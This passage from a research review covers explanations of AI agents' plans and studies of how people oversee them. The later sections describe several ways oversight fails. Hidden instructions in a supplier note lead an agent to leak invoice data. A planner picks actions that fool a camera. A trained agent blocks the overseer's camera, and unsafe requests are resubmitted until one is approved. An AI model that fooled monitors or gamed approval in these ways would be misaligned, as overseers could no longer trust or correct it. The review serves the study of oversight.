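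A robot can avoid having to explain itself by taking the route the person expects, but that route can be inefficient. In these tests, the robot's best plans averaged a plan cost of 5.5 and 2.5 corrections to the commander's map. Plans that already looked optimal on that map needed no corrections but had a plan cost of 16.

A minimal complete explanation compares the agent's plan with every possible alternative. *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (2024) describes a version in which people name the plans they expected, so the explanation only has to compare the agent's plan with those. This version can be shorter, but people may need to ask again about other plans.

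If a program guesses the foil, meaning the alternative the person has in mind, it may answer the wrong question. Krarup and colleagues give the example of the bank robber Willie Sutton, who was asked why he robbed banks and replied that this was where the money was. His answer explains why he chose banks over other targets, but not why he was a robber. Winikoff (2026) encountered this problem in *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents*, which studies agents that choose from an explicit list of goals and plans. In one scenario, a pancake robot explained why it had used a spatula instead of tossing the pancake. Participants preferred a fuller explanation that also mentioned that the pancake was ready to flip. Winikoff suggests they may never have expected a toss.

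Among the study's 104 participants, contrastive explanations produced more trust than full ones. For the pancake robot, the median trust rating was 3.5 out of 5 with contrastive explanations and 3.0 with full ones. People who received no explanation rated the robot 3.33, which wasn't significantly different from either.

### Building an alternative policy

A policy learned by trial and error has no hand-written model to which a planner could add a constraint. Van der Waa, van Diggelen and colleagues (2018), in *Contrastive explanations for reinforcement learning in terms of expected consequences*, instead turn the person's question into a foil policy. They add a bonus to the agent's learned action values:

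Q_foil(s, a) = Q_agent(s, a) + bonus(s, a)

Only the actions in the person's question receive the bonus. If a robot trained by Q-learning values the right corridor at −55 and the left at −70, a bonus of more than 15 makes it turn left. The bonus is proportional to exp(−(d/σ)²), where d is the distance from the state in question and the designer sets σ. At a distance of σ, 37% of the bonus remains, and at 3σ almost none, so the agent gradually returns to its own policy. A transition model simulates the agent's policy and the foil, which is the policy with the bonus added, and classifiers translate the results into terms such as "next to a trap". The explanation then lists the consequences that occur under the agent's policy but not under the foil.

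This usefully shows what the agent would probably do if someone pushed it towards the alternative, but the agent never compared the two policies. If the agent has no transition model, van der Waa and colleagues suggest training one separately, so the "expected consequences" come from a model the agent has never used. They also suggest following the most probable transition at each step when outcomes are uncertain. A route with a 10% risk of an accident at each of five steps would then look safe, although the chance of at least one accident is 41%.

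A pilot survey asked 82 people to choose between example explanations for an agent in a small grid world. They tended to prefer detailed explanations of the agent's overall strategy to explanations of its next action. They didn't have to predict or correct the agent's actions, so the survey can't show whether the explanations were useful.

### What would have had to be different

A user who can't retrain an agent may still be able to change its surroundings. For this, they need what *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024) calls a counterfactual explanation, which identifies a change in the input that would have led to another outcome. A contrastive explanation instead describes how two outcomes differ.

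In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models*, Singh, Alabdulkarim and colleagues (2025) use a reverse world model to explain why an agent rejected an alternative. They trained it alongside a DreamerV3 agent's ordinary world model, on the same experience in reverse order, so that it predicts the previous scene from an action and its result. When a user names the action they expected, the ordinary model predicts where it would have led, and the reverse model generates a scene that could have come before that result. The user can compare this scene with the real one to find out what led the agent to reject the action.

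The team tested this on 70 people, who watched an agent fail to make coffee in a game world where someone had moved, blocked or removed an object. Participants had to identify both the object and the change, with a 1-in-16 chance of guessing correctly. Everyone saw a video and four snapshots, but only one group saw the generated scenes.

| Change to the game world | Correct with generated scenes | Correct without |
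|---|---|---|
| Removed a non-essential object | 27% | 3% |
| Moved an essential object | 86% | 33% |
| Blocked an essential object | 62% | 27% |
| Removed an essential object | 84% | 42% |
| All four | 65% | 27% |

These are large improvements, and the generated scenes didn't lengthen the task. However, the team had deliberately trained each agent in a world that never changed, so that it would fail when something did. A generated scene therefore mostly showed how that world had looked in training. An ordinary picture of the unaltered world might have helped just as much, but no group in the study received one.

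The reverse model also learns only which scenes tended to come before an action, so the policy might not choose that action in the generated scene. Engineers can check by giving the scene to the policy. If it still chooses something else, rearranging the kitchen to match the scene won't get the agent to take the action the user wanted.

### Comparisons from outside the policy

Alabdulkarim, Singh and colleagues (2022), in *Experiential Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*, trained additional networks called influence predictors. Each one learns from the agent's experience how a single source of reward or punishment, such as a goal or a flight of stairs, makes some places better or worse than others. The predictors have no effect on what the agent does. When a user asks why the agent didn't go up, the program simulates the agent's path and one that starts by going up, and compares the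 average influences along both. It might answer that the upper path passes close to dangerous stairs.

In a test with 81 people, 86% of those who read such explanations correctly predicted the agent's direction in two further episodes. The figure was 67% for people who saw the average value of each path, 63% for those who saw a map of the agent's values, and 55% for those who saw no explanation. Only the difference between 86% and 55% was statistically significant.

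The influence predictors are related to the agent's choices but don't reproduce them. When the team used them to predict the agent's actions, they were right 72% of the time, or 76% with an additional classifier. Agreement was higher where the influences were strong. The way they learn can also exaggerate danger. The target for a danger c is

|r_c| + γ · max U_c(s′, a′)

where r_c is the punishment received, U_c is the influence, and the maximum covers all possible next actions a′. The predictor therefore estimates how soon the agent could reach the danger if it headed straight for it. With γ = 0.9 and a punishment of 1, the influence three steps from the stairs is 0.81, even for an agent that always walks past them safely. An explanation could then cite the stairs although they hadn't lowered the route's value for the agent. The belief maps that Yau and colleagues proposed avoid this problem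 by following the agent's own next action.

*Integrating Counterfactual Simulations with Language Models for Explaining Multi-Agent Behaviour* (Gyevnár, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) presents AXIS, which lets a language model choose what to simulate. In one of the simulated traffic scenarios used to test it, a car cuts in front of another and slows down, and the car behind changes lanes. If a user asks why the rear car changed lanes, the language model can remove the front car from the simulation, and the rear car then stays in its lane. It can also force the rear car to stay in its lane behind the front car, and the rear car then has to slow down. After up to ten rounds of such experiments, the language model writes an explanation.

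If the simulator reproduces the driving policy accurately, removing the front car shows that the rear car's lane change depended on it. Forcing the rear car to stay in its lane shows that staying would have been slower, but not that the car had predicted the delay. The second experiment therefore doesn't fully support an explanation such as "it changed lanes to avoid slowing down."

Gyevnár and colleagues tested AXIS with five language models in ten scenarios, using another language model to judge the explanations. On a scale from 1 to 5, correctness was 0.23 to 0.64 points higher than for explanations written without a simulator. But this overstates the improvement, because the team used the best-scoring AXIS explanation from all rounds, while the comparison explanations weren't selected this way. AXIS also did poorly when other drivers behaved irrationally or were hidden from view. The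 language models never used the simulator to make another driver behave irrationally, so they had no evidence of its effect.

### Alternatives the agent never considered

Suppose the nurse asks why the robot didn't go through the courtyard. At the fork, the robot simulated only the two corridors. The explainer now simulates the courtyard, predicts 70 seconds, and answers that the robot avoided it because it takes 15 seconds longer than the right corridor. That prediction may be accurate, but it did not affect the robot's choice. If the courtyard had taken only 30 seconds, the robot would still have turned right. Some explainers add branches to a search tree on request, and those branches did not affect the agent's choice either.

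Agents can also dismiss an alternative without simulating it. The Tug of War agent's ranker discarded most purchases before the search began. If a player asks why the agent rejected one of them, the true reason is its low rank, whatever a later simulation predicts. Winikoff's agents have a recorded reason for every listed option they pass over. For example, an agent used its own staff card instead of a colleague's because it had its own card and preferred to use it. The agents have no such reason for an option that isn't on the list.

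A simulation of the rejected alternative may also be wrong, because learned models such as MuZero's tend to be less accurate for actions that the agent rarely takes. If a robot takes the left corridor on 1% of 10,000 training trips and meets a cart on 5% of those, its model has to learn what carts do there from about five examples. Singh et al. and Alabdulkarim et al. both acknowledge this weakness in their methods. As an agent gets better at avoiding an option, it collects less new evidence about it. A display could at least show how often the agent had tried the option.

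Hand-written models don't depend on the agent's experience, but they can omit something that matters for the rejected alternative. A planner may report that the courtyard is the fastest route because its model leaves out the fact that the paving is icy in winter.

One might reply that the history of the decision often doesn't matter. A nurse deciding whether to send the robot through the courtyard needs to know how long the trip would take and whether it is safe. For this, an accurate new simulation is better than an inaccurate recorded one. If the robot turned right because of an imaginary cart, the recorded estimate of 100 seconds explains the turn, but the nurse should rely on the new estimate of 40 seconds.

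This reply suits someone who has to choose what happens next, but not an engineer. If the robot simulated the courtyard route and overestimated the time, the engineer should improve the world model. If it never considered the courtyard, the engineer has to add that route to the options instead. An auditor may also judge a robot that overlooked a safe route differently from one that considered the route and misjudged it.

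| Question | Suitable answer |
|---|---|
| Should the robot take the courtyard now? | A new simulation with the latest observations, and an indication of how reliable it is |
| Why didn't the robot take the courtyard? | The recorded prediction or rule that excluded it, or a statement that the robot didn't consider it |
| Could the robot have known that the courtyard was better? | A new simulation that uses only the model and observations the robot had at the time |

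The first two answers can be the same if the nurse asks before the robot moves. The planner can then add the courtyard to the routes it compares. If it predicts that the courtyard would take 70 seconds, the robot still turns right, but "the courtyard is slower" is now one of its reasons, because a prediction of 30 seconds would have sent it through the courtyard.

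## What human overseers gain from seeing a plan

A display can pass every test of faithfulness and still not help the person who reads it. Suppose the hospital robot turns because of the cart it predicted, goes where the screen shows, and finds the corridor as clear as predicted. A nurse may still misread the screen, ignore it, or approve every route out of habit. Studies of displays measure several benefits, and success on one is weak evidence of success on the others.

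| What a study can measure | What it would mean in the hospital |
|---|---|
| Liking | The nurse finds the display clear and satisfying |
| Prediction | The nurse can tell which way the robot will go at an unfamiliar fork |
| Error detection | The nurse stops the robot when its route leads through a ward in quarantine |
| Calibrated trust | The nurse trusts good plans and distrusts bad ones |

Overall accuracy can hide poor error detection. If 95 of 100 plans are good, a nurse who approves all of them unread is right 95% of the time and catches none of the bad ones. A nurse who stops four of the five bad plans but also rejects ten good ones is right only 89% of the time.

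The paratransit survey measured how much people liked the explainer, while participants in the Tug of War and coffee-making studies were asked to find out what had gone wrong.

### Learning from clips of behaviour

Overseers who can't see an agent's plans can watch recordings of what it has done. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Policies through Counterfactual Trajectories* (Frost, Watkins and colleagues, 2021) tested whether such clips help people predict how an agent will behave in situations unfamiliar to it. The agent had to reach a goal in a small grid world with four rooms. In training it had always started in the same room, and it usually failed when it started in the room used for the test. Participants watched ten clips and then picked the agent's real behaviour in the test from three videos. The researchers had designed the other two videos, one showing an agent that always succeeded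 and the other showing a visibly different kind of failure. Other participants predicted whether the agent would succeed from various starting points.

| Clips that participants watched | Picked the agent's real behaviour | Predicted success or failure correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Random runs from the usual room | 4% | 63% |
| Runs with the moments when the agent was most certain of its action | 15% | 64% |
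| Runs from unusual places | 36% | 69% |

Random guessing would give 33% in the first task, so people who had watched ordinary clips did far worse than chance. Frost and colleagues noticed that many participants assumed an agent that does well in one situation does well everywhere, which probably led them to pick the video of the successful agent. For the clips in the last row, a separate program first steered the agent to a random place it could reach, and the agent then took over. These clips removed the false impression but brought people only to about chance level. Each group in the first task had just ten people, and the differences in the second task were not statistically significant.

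Every clip accurately showed what the agent did. Accurate rollouts could mislead in the same way if they all come from familiar conditions. A nurse who has watched a robot make fifty smooth trips along dry corridors knows little about how it handles a wet one.

*ASQ-IT* (Amitai, Amir and Avni, 2025) lets viewers choose the clips. Using drop-down menus, a viewer can ask, for example, for recordings in which a simulated car starts in lane 1 behind another car and ends in lane 4. The program translates the request into temporal logic and searches a library of recorded drives for matching clips. In a first study with 40 people, about 90% answered correctly on four of six multiple-choice questions about what queries meant. This shows that people can use the menus, but it doesn't show that they understand how the car behaves.

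In a second study, Amitai and colleagues tested fault-finding by building a car that drove normally until it was in lane 2 and directly above another car on the screen. From then on, it tried to hit other cars. Eight graduate students looked for the trigger using queries, while five watched clips that an algorithm had selected as important. Four of the eight found the exact trigger, compared with one of the five. With so few people, a difference at least this favourable to the query tool would occur about a third of the time even if the tool had no effect.

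How the students worked is more informative. Six of the eight who could make queries revised their first guess after testing it. In the other group, four of the five had the right trigger among their first guesses, but three dropped it for a vaguer answer because they couldn't call up clips to test it. The query group was also more satisfied. However, the researchers had defined the fault in terms the menus offered. The menus had no entry for speed, so a fault that depended on speed would have been much harder to find.

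### Previews of motion and outcomes

Unlike clips of past behavior, a plan shows what an agent is about to do. Rosen, Whitney and colleagues tested such a preview in *Communicating Robot Arm Motion Intent Through Mixed Reality Head-mounted Displays* (2017). Their headset drew a robot arm's planned path over the wearer's view of the real arm and table. Thirty-two people judged whether each planned movement would hit blocks on the table. With the headset, they were 16% more accurate and 62% faster than with the better of two alternatives, an ordinary screen and no preview.

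Participants only had to judge where a fixed path would go, not whether the movement was a good idea. This narrow kind of prediction suits someone working beside a robot, but the preview can become out of date if the robot replans halfway. An overlay has one advantage over a generated video, because the wearer still sees the real table. If the robot's model puts a block in the wrong place, the wearer may see the planned path run through the real block, whereas a generated video would show the block where the model placed it.

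*Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human–Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management* (Mercado et al., 2016) studied a harder decision. Participants played the operator of several unmanned vehicles, and a software agent recommended a first and a second plan for each mission. The first plan was wrong in three of every eight missions because of outside information, such as the commander's intentions, so an operator who always accepted it would have been right 62.5% of the time. The simplest display showed the basic plans, a fuller one added the agent's reasoning, and the fullest also showed projected outcomes and their uncertainty.

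Operators made better decisions with the fuller displays, with no increase in workload or response time. They also trusted the agent more, but that is a benefit only if they trusted the right plans. Since the fullest display also included the agent's reasoning, the overall trend doesn't show how much the projections contributed. Operators also had information that the agent's recommendation didn't take into account, and a display that shows the agent's assumptions is most useful to someone who knows which of them are false.

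### Plausible plans and misplaced trust

In *Plan-Then-Execute*, He, Demartini and Gadiraju (2025) measured trust directly in a study of 248 people who used a simulated assistant for six everyday tasks. The assistant, which ran on GPT-3.5-turbo, wrote a plan in numbered steps and then turned each main step into one action. Participants were split into four groups of 60 to 64, based on whether they could edit the plan and whether they could correct the actions during execution.

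For every task, participants said whether they trusted the plan to produce a correct outcome. He and colleagues rated each plan's quality from 1 to 5 and counted only a 5 as flawless. They considered trust calibrated if a participant trusted a flawless plan or distrusted a flawed one. Where groups differed, the table gives the range across them.

| Task | Calibrated trust | Quality of original plan | Quality when people could edit |
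|---|---|---|---|
| Two currency exchanges | 11–27% | 2.0 | 2.3–2.4 |
| Credit card payment | 11–21% | 3.0 | 2.9 |
| Television repair | 3–10% | 3.0 | 2.7–2.9 |
| Alarms | 80–97% | 5.0 | 4.3–4.8 |
| Flights | 82–90% | 5.0 | 4.6–4.8 |
| Trip to Japan | 75–85% | 5.0 | 4.6–4.7 |

Averaged over the six tasks, trust was calibrated about 50% of the time in every group. Someone who trusted all six original plans without reading them would get the same score, because three were flawless. The people who couldn't edit came close to doing this, trusting 87% of the flawed plans and 87% of the flawless ones. Being able to edit plans or correct actions didn't significantly improve calibration. He and colleagues suggest that the plans' clear, logical structure made them look trustworthy even when they were wrong.

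Editing significantly improved only the currency plan. The plan put both exchanges in a single step, but the assistant could carry out only one action per step, so it left one exchange out. A participant who had forgotten the one-action rule from the tutorial could read the plan carefully and find nothing wrong with it. Nobody who had to use the original plan got a correct result, compared with 10% and 13% in the groups that could edit.

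People also made flawless plans worse. In the alarm task, the groups that used the original plan succeeded 95% and 89% of the time, while the groups that could edit it succeeded 75% and 82% of the time. Taking part in planning raised people's mental workload and lowered their confidence in the plan.

Correcting actions during execution helped most on the task of planning a trip to Japan. The plan was flawless, but the assistant often chose an itinerary that didn't fit the request. The success rate was 3% to 6% without corrections and 22% to 23% with them. Across all tasks, about a third of flawless plans still led to a wrong result, so even perfect judgment of the plans would not have prevented every failure.

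He and colleagues propose, but did not test, showing the predicted action next to each step while people edit the plan. This would bring the plan closer to a rollout. In the currency task, people would have seen only one predicted exchange next to a step that described two.

Another possible remedy is to limit what an edit can change. *How to Steer Your Multi-Agent System* (He, Kim and colleagues, 2026), by a different team, describes a prototype planner that displays its plan as a graph of subtasks. Users can select a few subtasks and ask a language model to revise only those. They can also run a single subtask and look at its output before running the others, so they can judge that part of the plan by its result instead of by how it reads.

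GPT-3.5-turbo is out of date, and current agents would make few of the mistakes in these six plans. But people may be no better at judging plans than before, and when flaws are rarer and harder to see, reviewers have less reason to look for them and less chance of finding them.

### People reviewing newer agents

Much of the 2026 research on newer agents has people review single actions or finished work, not whole plans. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing a display of consequences. In one of its examples, a user asks an agent to send an auditor only the summary totals from a set of invoices. Hidden instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv. The agent then asks for permission to send that file to the auditor. The request looks harmless because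 the auditor is an approved recipient and the file name is ordinary.

Eighty people each made 12 such decisions, with one of four displays. Half of the requests broke the user's rules.

| What the display contained | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
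| Those details, the user's rules and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, with the consequence spelled out | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

In the invoice example, the last display showed that the attachment came from raw invoice rows and that the agent was about to send it to the auditor. The reviewer had to decide whether this broke the rules. Most of the drop in unsafe approvals came from adding facts. Spelling out the consequence lowered the rate by an estimated 7.9 percentage points more, but the plausible range runs from a drop of 19.7 points to a rise of 3.8.

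*From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a study of developers who use coding agents, presents the hypothesis that previewing an action's effects improves decisions, not just confidence. Hossain and colleagues' result gives this some support but doesn't settle it. Even with the best display, people approved about a quarter of the unsafe requests. When a violation depended on links between several steps, they were shown either the full log or the consequence spelled out, and approved 7 of 30 in each case. Outside an experiment, far fewer than half of the requests would be unsafe, and reviewers might be less alert.

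A record of sensible steps can persuade people that a wrong result is right. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, ran three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology company, on an agent that browses the web. In one task, the agent had to compare the cost of an aquarium's annual passes and daily tickets. In six of the 12 completed attempts, it couldn't find the youth price and estimated it instead. Only three of those six participants noticed. A plan to look up and compare the prices would have been reasonable, but as *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) points out, someone who approves a high-level plan can't catch an error in the details of a single action.

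The second study compared summaries of finished runs. When the agent's answer was wrong, participants recognised this 39% of the time when shown a flowchart of its steps and 65% of the time when shown a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The displays covered different tasks, which may explain part of the difference. People who accepted wrong answers often explained that the agent's process seemed reasonable or logical.

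In the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues used runs by GPT-5 and a new display that linked the list of requirements and assumptions to the log and screenshots. Participants judged 77% of answers correctly with this display and 73% with the ordinary log, but the study was too small for that difference to be meaningful. When they accepted a wrong answer, their confidence averaged 4.8 out of 7 with the new display and 3.6 with the ordinary log. The new display put a green tick next to each requirement the log recorded as complete, even if the log was wrong. Those ticks may have made people more confident without making them more accurate.

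Confidence was just as poor a guide in a study of programmers. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, gave 36 people agent-written code that sometimes contained a defect the visible checks didn't detect. They fixed 28 of 71 such defects. In 34 of the other 43 cases, they rated their confidence that the code met the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 on the others.

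A visible failure made people more careful, but perhaps only briefly. They fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects when the previous task had failed its checks, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came between the failure and the defect. They were reviewing finished code, which they could run on their own examples, whereas a written plan offers fewer ways to check.

People at work may review less than they do in a laboratory. In a survey for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), 30.8% of software practitioners reported reviewing changes step by step, and 42.1% sometimes cut short or skipped their review of the agent's reasoning because of time, fatigue or too much information. It is also hard to watch the plan and the agent at once. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), people supervised agents on websites with manipulative designs, such as hidden terms. Eight participants described switching between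 the written plan and the live screen, and they often missed actions. Supervision still made people less likely to fall for the manipulation in 14 of 16 tasks, largely because they often stopped the agent when it did something unexpected. Even though they couldn't follow every action, the plan may have helped them know what to expect.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes approval of individual actions as "already showing strain" and lists reviewing plans before execution among the alternatives. Reviewing one plan takes less time than reviewing fifty actions. But no study described here compares the two methods with current agents, and the results for finished work suggest that overseers would often approve a sensible-looking plan whether or not it was sound.

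### When agents select plans for approval

The agents in these studies didn't search for plans that their reviewers would like. If approval affects which plans an agent proposes, even an accurate display of a plan can mislead. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center, describes this problem. In its example, an AI system guards a diamond in a vault by operating many mechanical devices. A model predicts what the vault's camera will record after any sequence of actions, and the planner chooses the actions whose predicted recording people would rate highest. Some actions might let a thief take the diamond and leave a picture of it in front of the camera. The model would then correctly predict that the recording will show a diamond, even though the diamond is gone.

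This display passes all three tests from the beginning of the report. The predicted images determined the choice, the system carries out the plan, and the camera records what the model predicted. The overseer is still misled, because they care about the diamond but the display shows only what the camera will record.

Choosing the best-looking plan can turn a rare failure into the usual result. Suppose 42 of the 1,000 plans a planner considers lead to a recording that looks safe, and that 40 of those protect the diamond while two fool the camera. If the planner picked one of the 42 at random, the diamond would be lost about 5% of the time. But real protection may involve smoke, alarms or a struggle in front of the lens, while a picture of a diamond looks perfect. If the planner picks the plan with the best-looking recording, it will therefore choose one of the two that fool the camera.

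Searching through more plans makes the problem worse. If one plan in 10,000 fools the camera, a search through 100 random plans has a 1% chance of including one, and a search through 100,000 will almost certainly include one. A more accurate model reduces the error when a planner picks the highest of many inaccurate scores. But here the predictions are already correct, so a more accurate model would only make it easier to find actions that fool the camera.

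The hospital robot could have the same problem without any thief. Suppose nurses approve routes by watching the predicted view from the robot's camera, and engineers train the robot to propose routes that nurses approve. Squeezing past a patient's bed looks alarming on screen. The robot could learn either to take a wider path or to turn its camera to the wall as it squeezes past. Nurses would approve both, so engineers who train on approval alone have no way to favour the wider path.

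Written plans are open to the same pressure. A developer who rewards an agent whenever a reviewer approves its plan also rewards bad plans whose flaws the reviewer misses. Letting an agent try again has a similar effect. With the best display in Hossain and colleagues' study, people approved 24.2% of unsafe requests. If an agent submitted five versions of an unsafe request, and each independently had this chance of approval, at least one would be approved 75% of the time. Real reviewers might become suspicious after the second or third version, or they might get tired of refusing.

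Adding sensors, such as a second camera or a scale under the diamond, helps if the planner can't find actions that fool all of them at once, but the planner now searches for those actions.

Christiano, Cotra and Xu look instead for a way to ask about facts the recording doesn't show. To predict the images correctly, the model may have to represent somewhere in its activations that the thief has taken the diamond. Another network, the reporter, could read those activations and answer the question "Is the diamond still in the vault?" Developers would train the reporter on cases where people know the right answer.

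This training can produce either a direct translator, which reports what the model represents about the diamond, or a human simulator, which reports what a person would believe after watching the recording. The two give the same response whenever people know the answer, so the training data doesn't distinguish between them. They disagree when the recording misleads people, which is when the overseer needs the reporter.

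The report considers several ways to favour the direct translator, such as penalising reporters that are complex or slow, and describes a possible counterexample to each. It asks for a method that works even in the worst case, so a method that fails this standard might still work on many real systems. Developers could also stage thefts with a covered camera and train the reporter on the true answers, but this covers only the tricks they have thought of. The probes for Sokoban networks largely avoid the problem because researchers could check the probes' answers against what happened in the game.

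Another reply is to have overseers approve each step on its merits, without rewarding the agent for how the outcome looks. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues tested this idea in *MONA* (2025). In one small game, an agent earned a reward for each box it pushed into a hole, and a camera was supposed to stop it after the first. With ordinary training, the agent learned to block the camera with a box so that it could push in more. When the researchers instead trained it to consider only the immediate reward for each step, including the overseer's approval, it did not learn to block the camera, because doing so brought no immediate benefit.

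This training protects against tricks that take several steps to work, but not against a single step that looks good and does harm. It also gives up some useful plans, because the agent won't learn a step whose value becomes clear only later unless the overseer can see that value in advance.

People who approve steps must also recognise the harmful ones, and sometimes no single step looks harmful. In the invoice example, copying rows into a file and sending a file to an approved auditor are both normal work. Hossain and colleagues therefore use a monitor that records where the contents of each file came from, without relying on the agent's own account. In a test without human reviewers, the monitor detected 89.2% of 120 violations. When it could block actions itself, the share of unsafe effects that one agent carried out fell from 43.3% to 5.0%.

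The reviewer's screen won't show a violation that the monitor misses. The monitor also relies on the agent being unable to alter the record of what happened to a file. A vault would need an equally secure record of where the diamond is, which a camera or scale can't provide if the planner can tamper with it.
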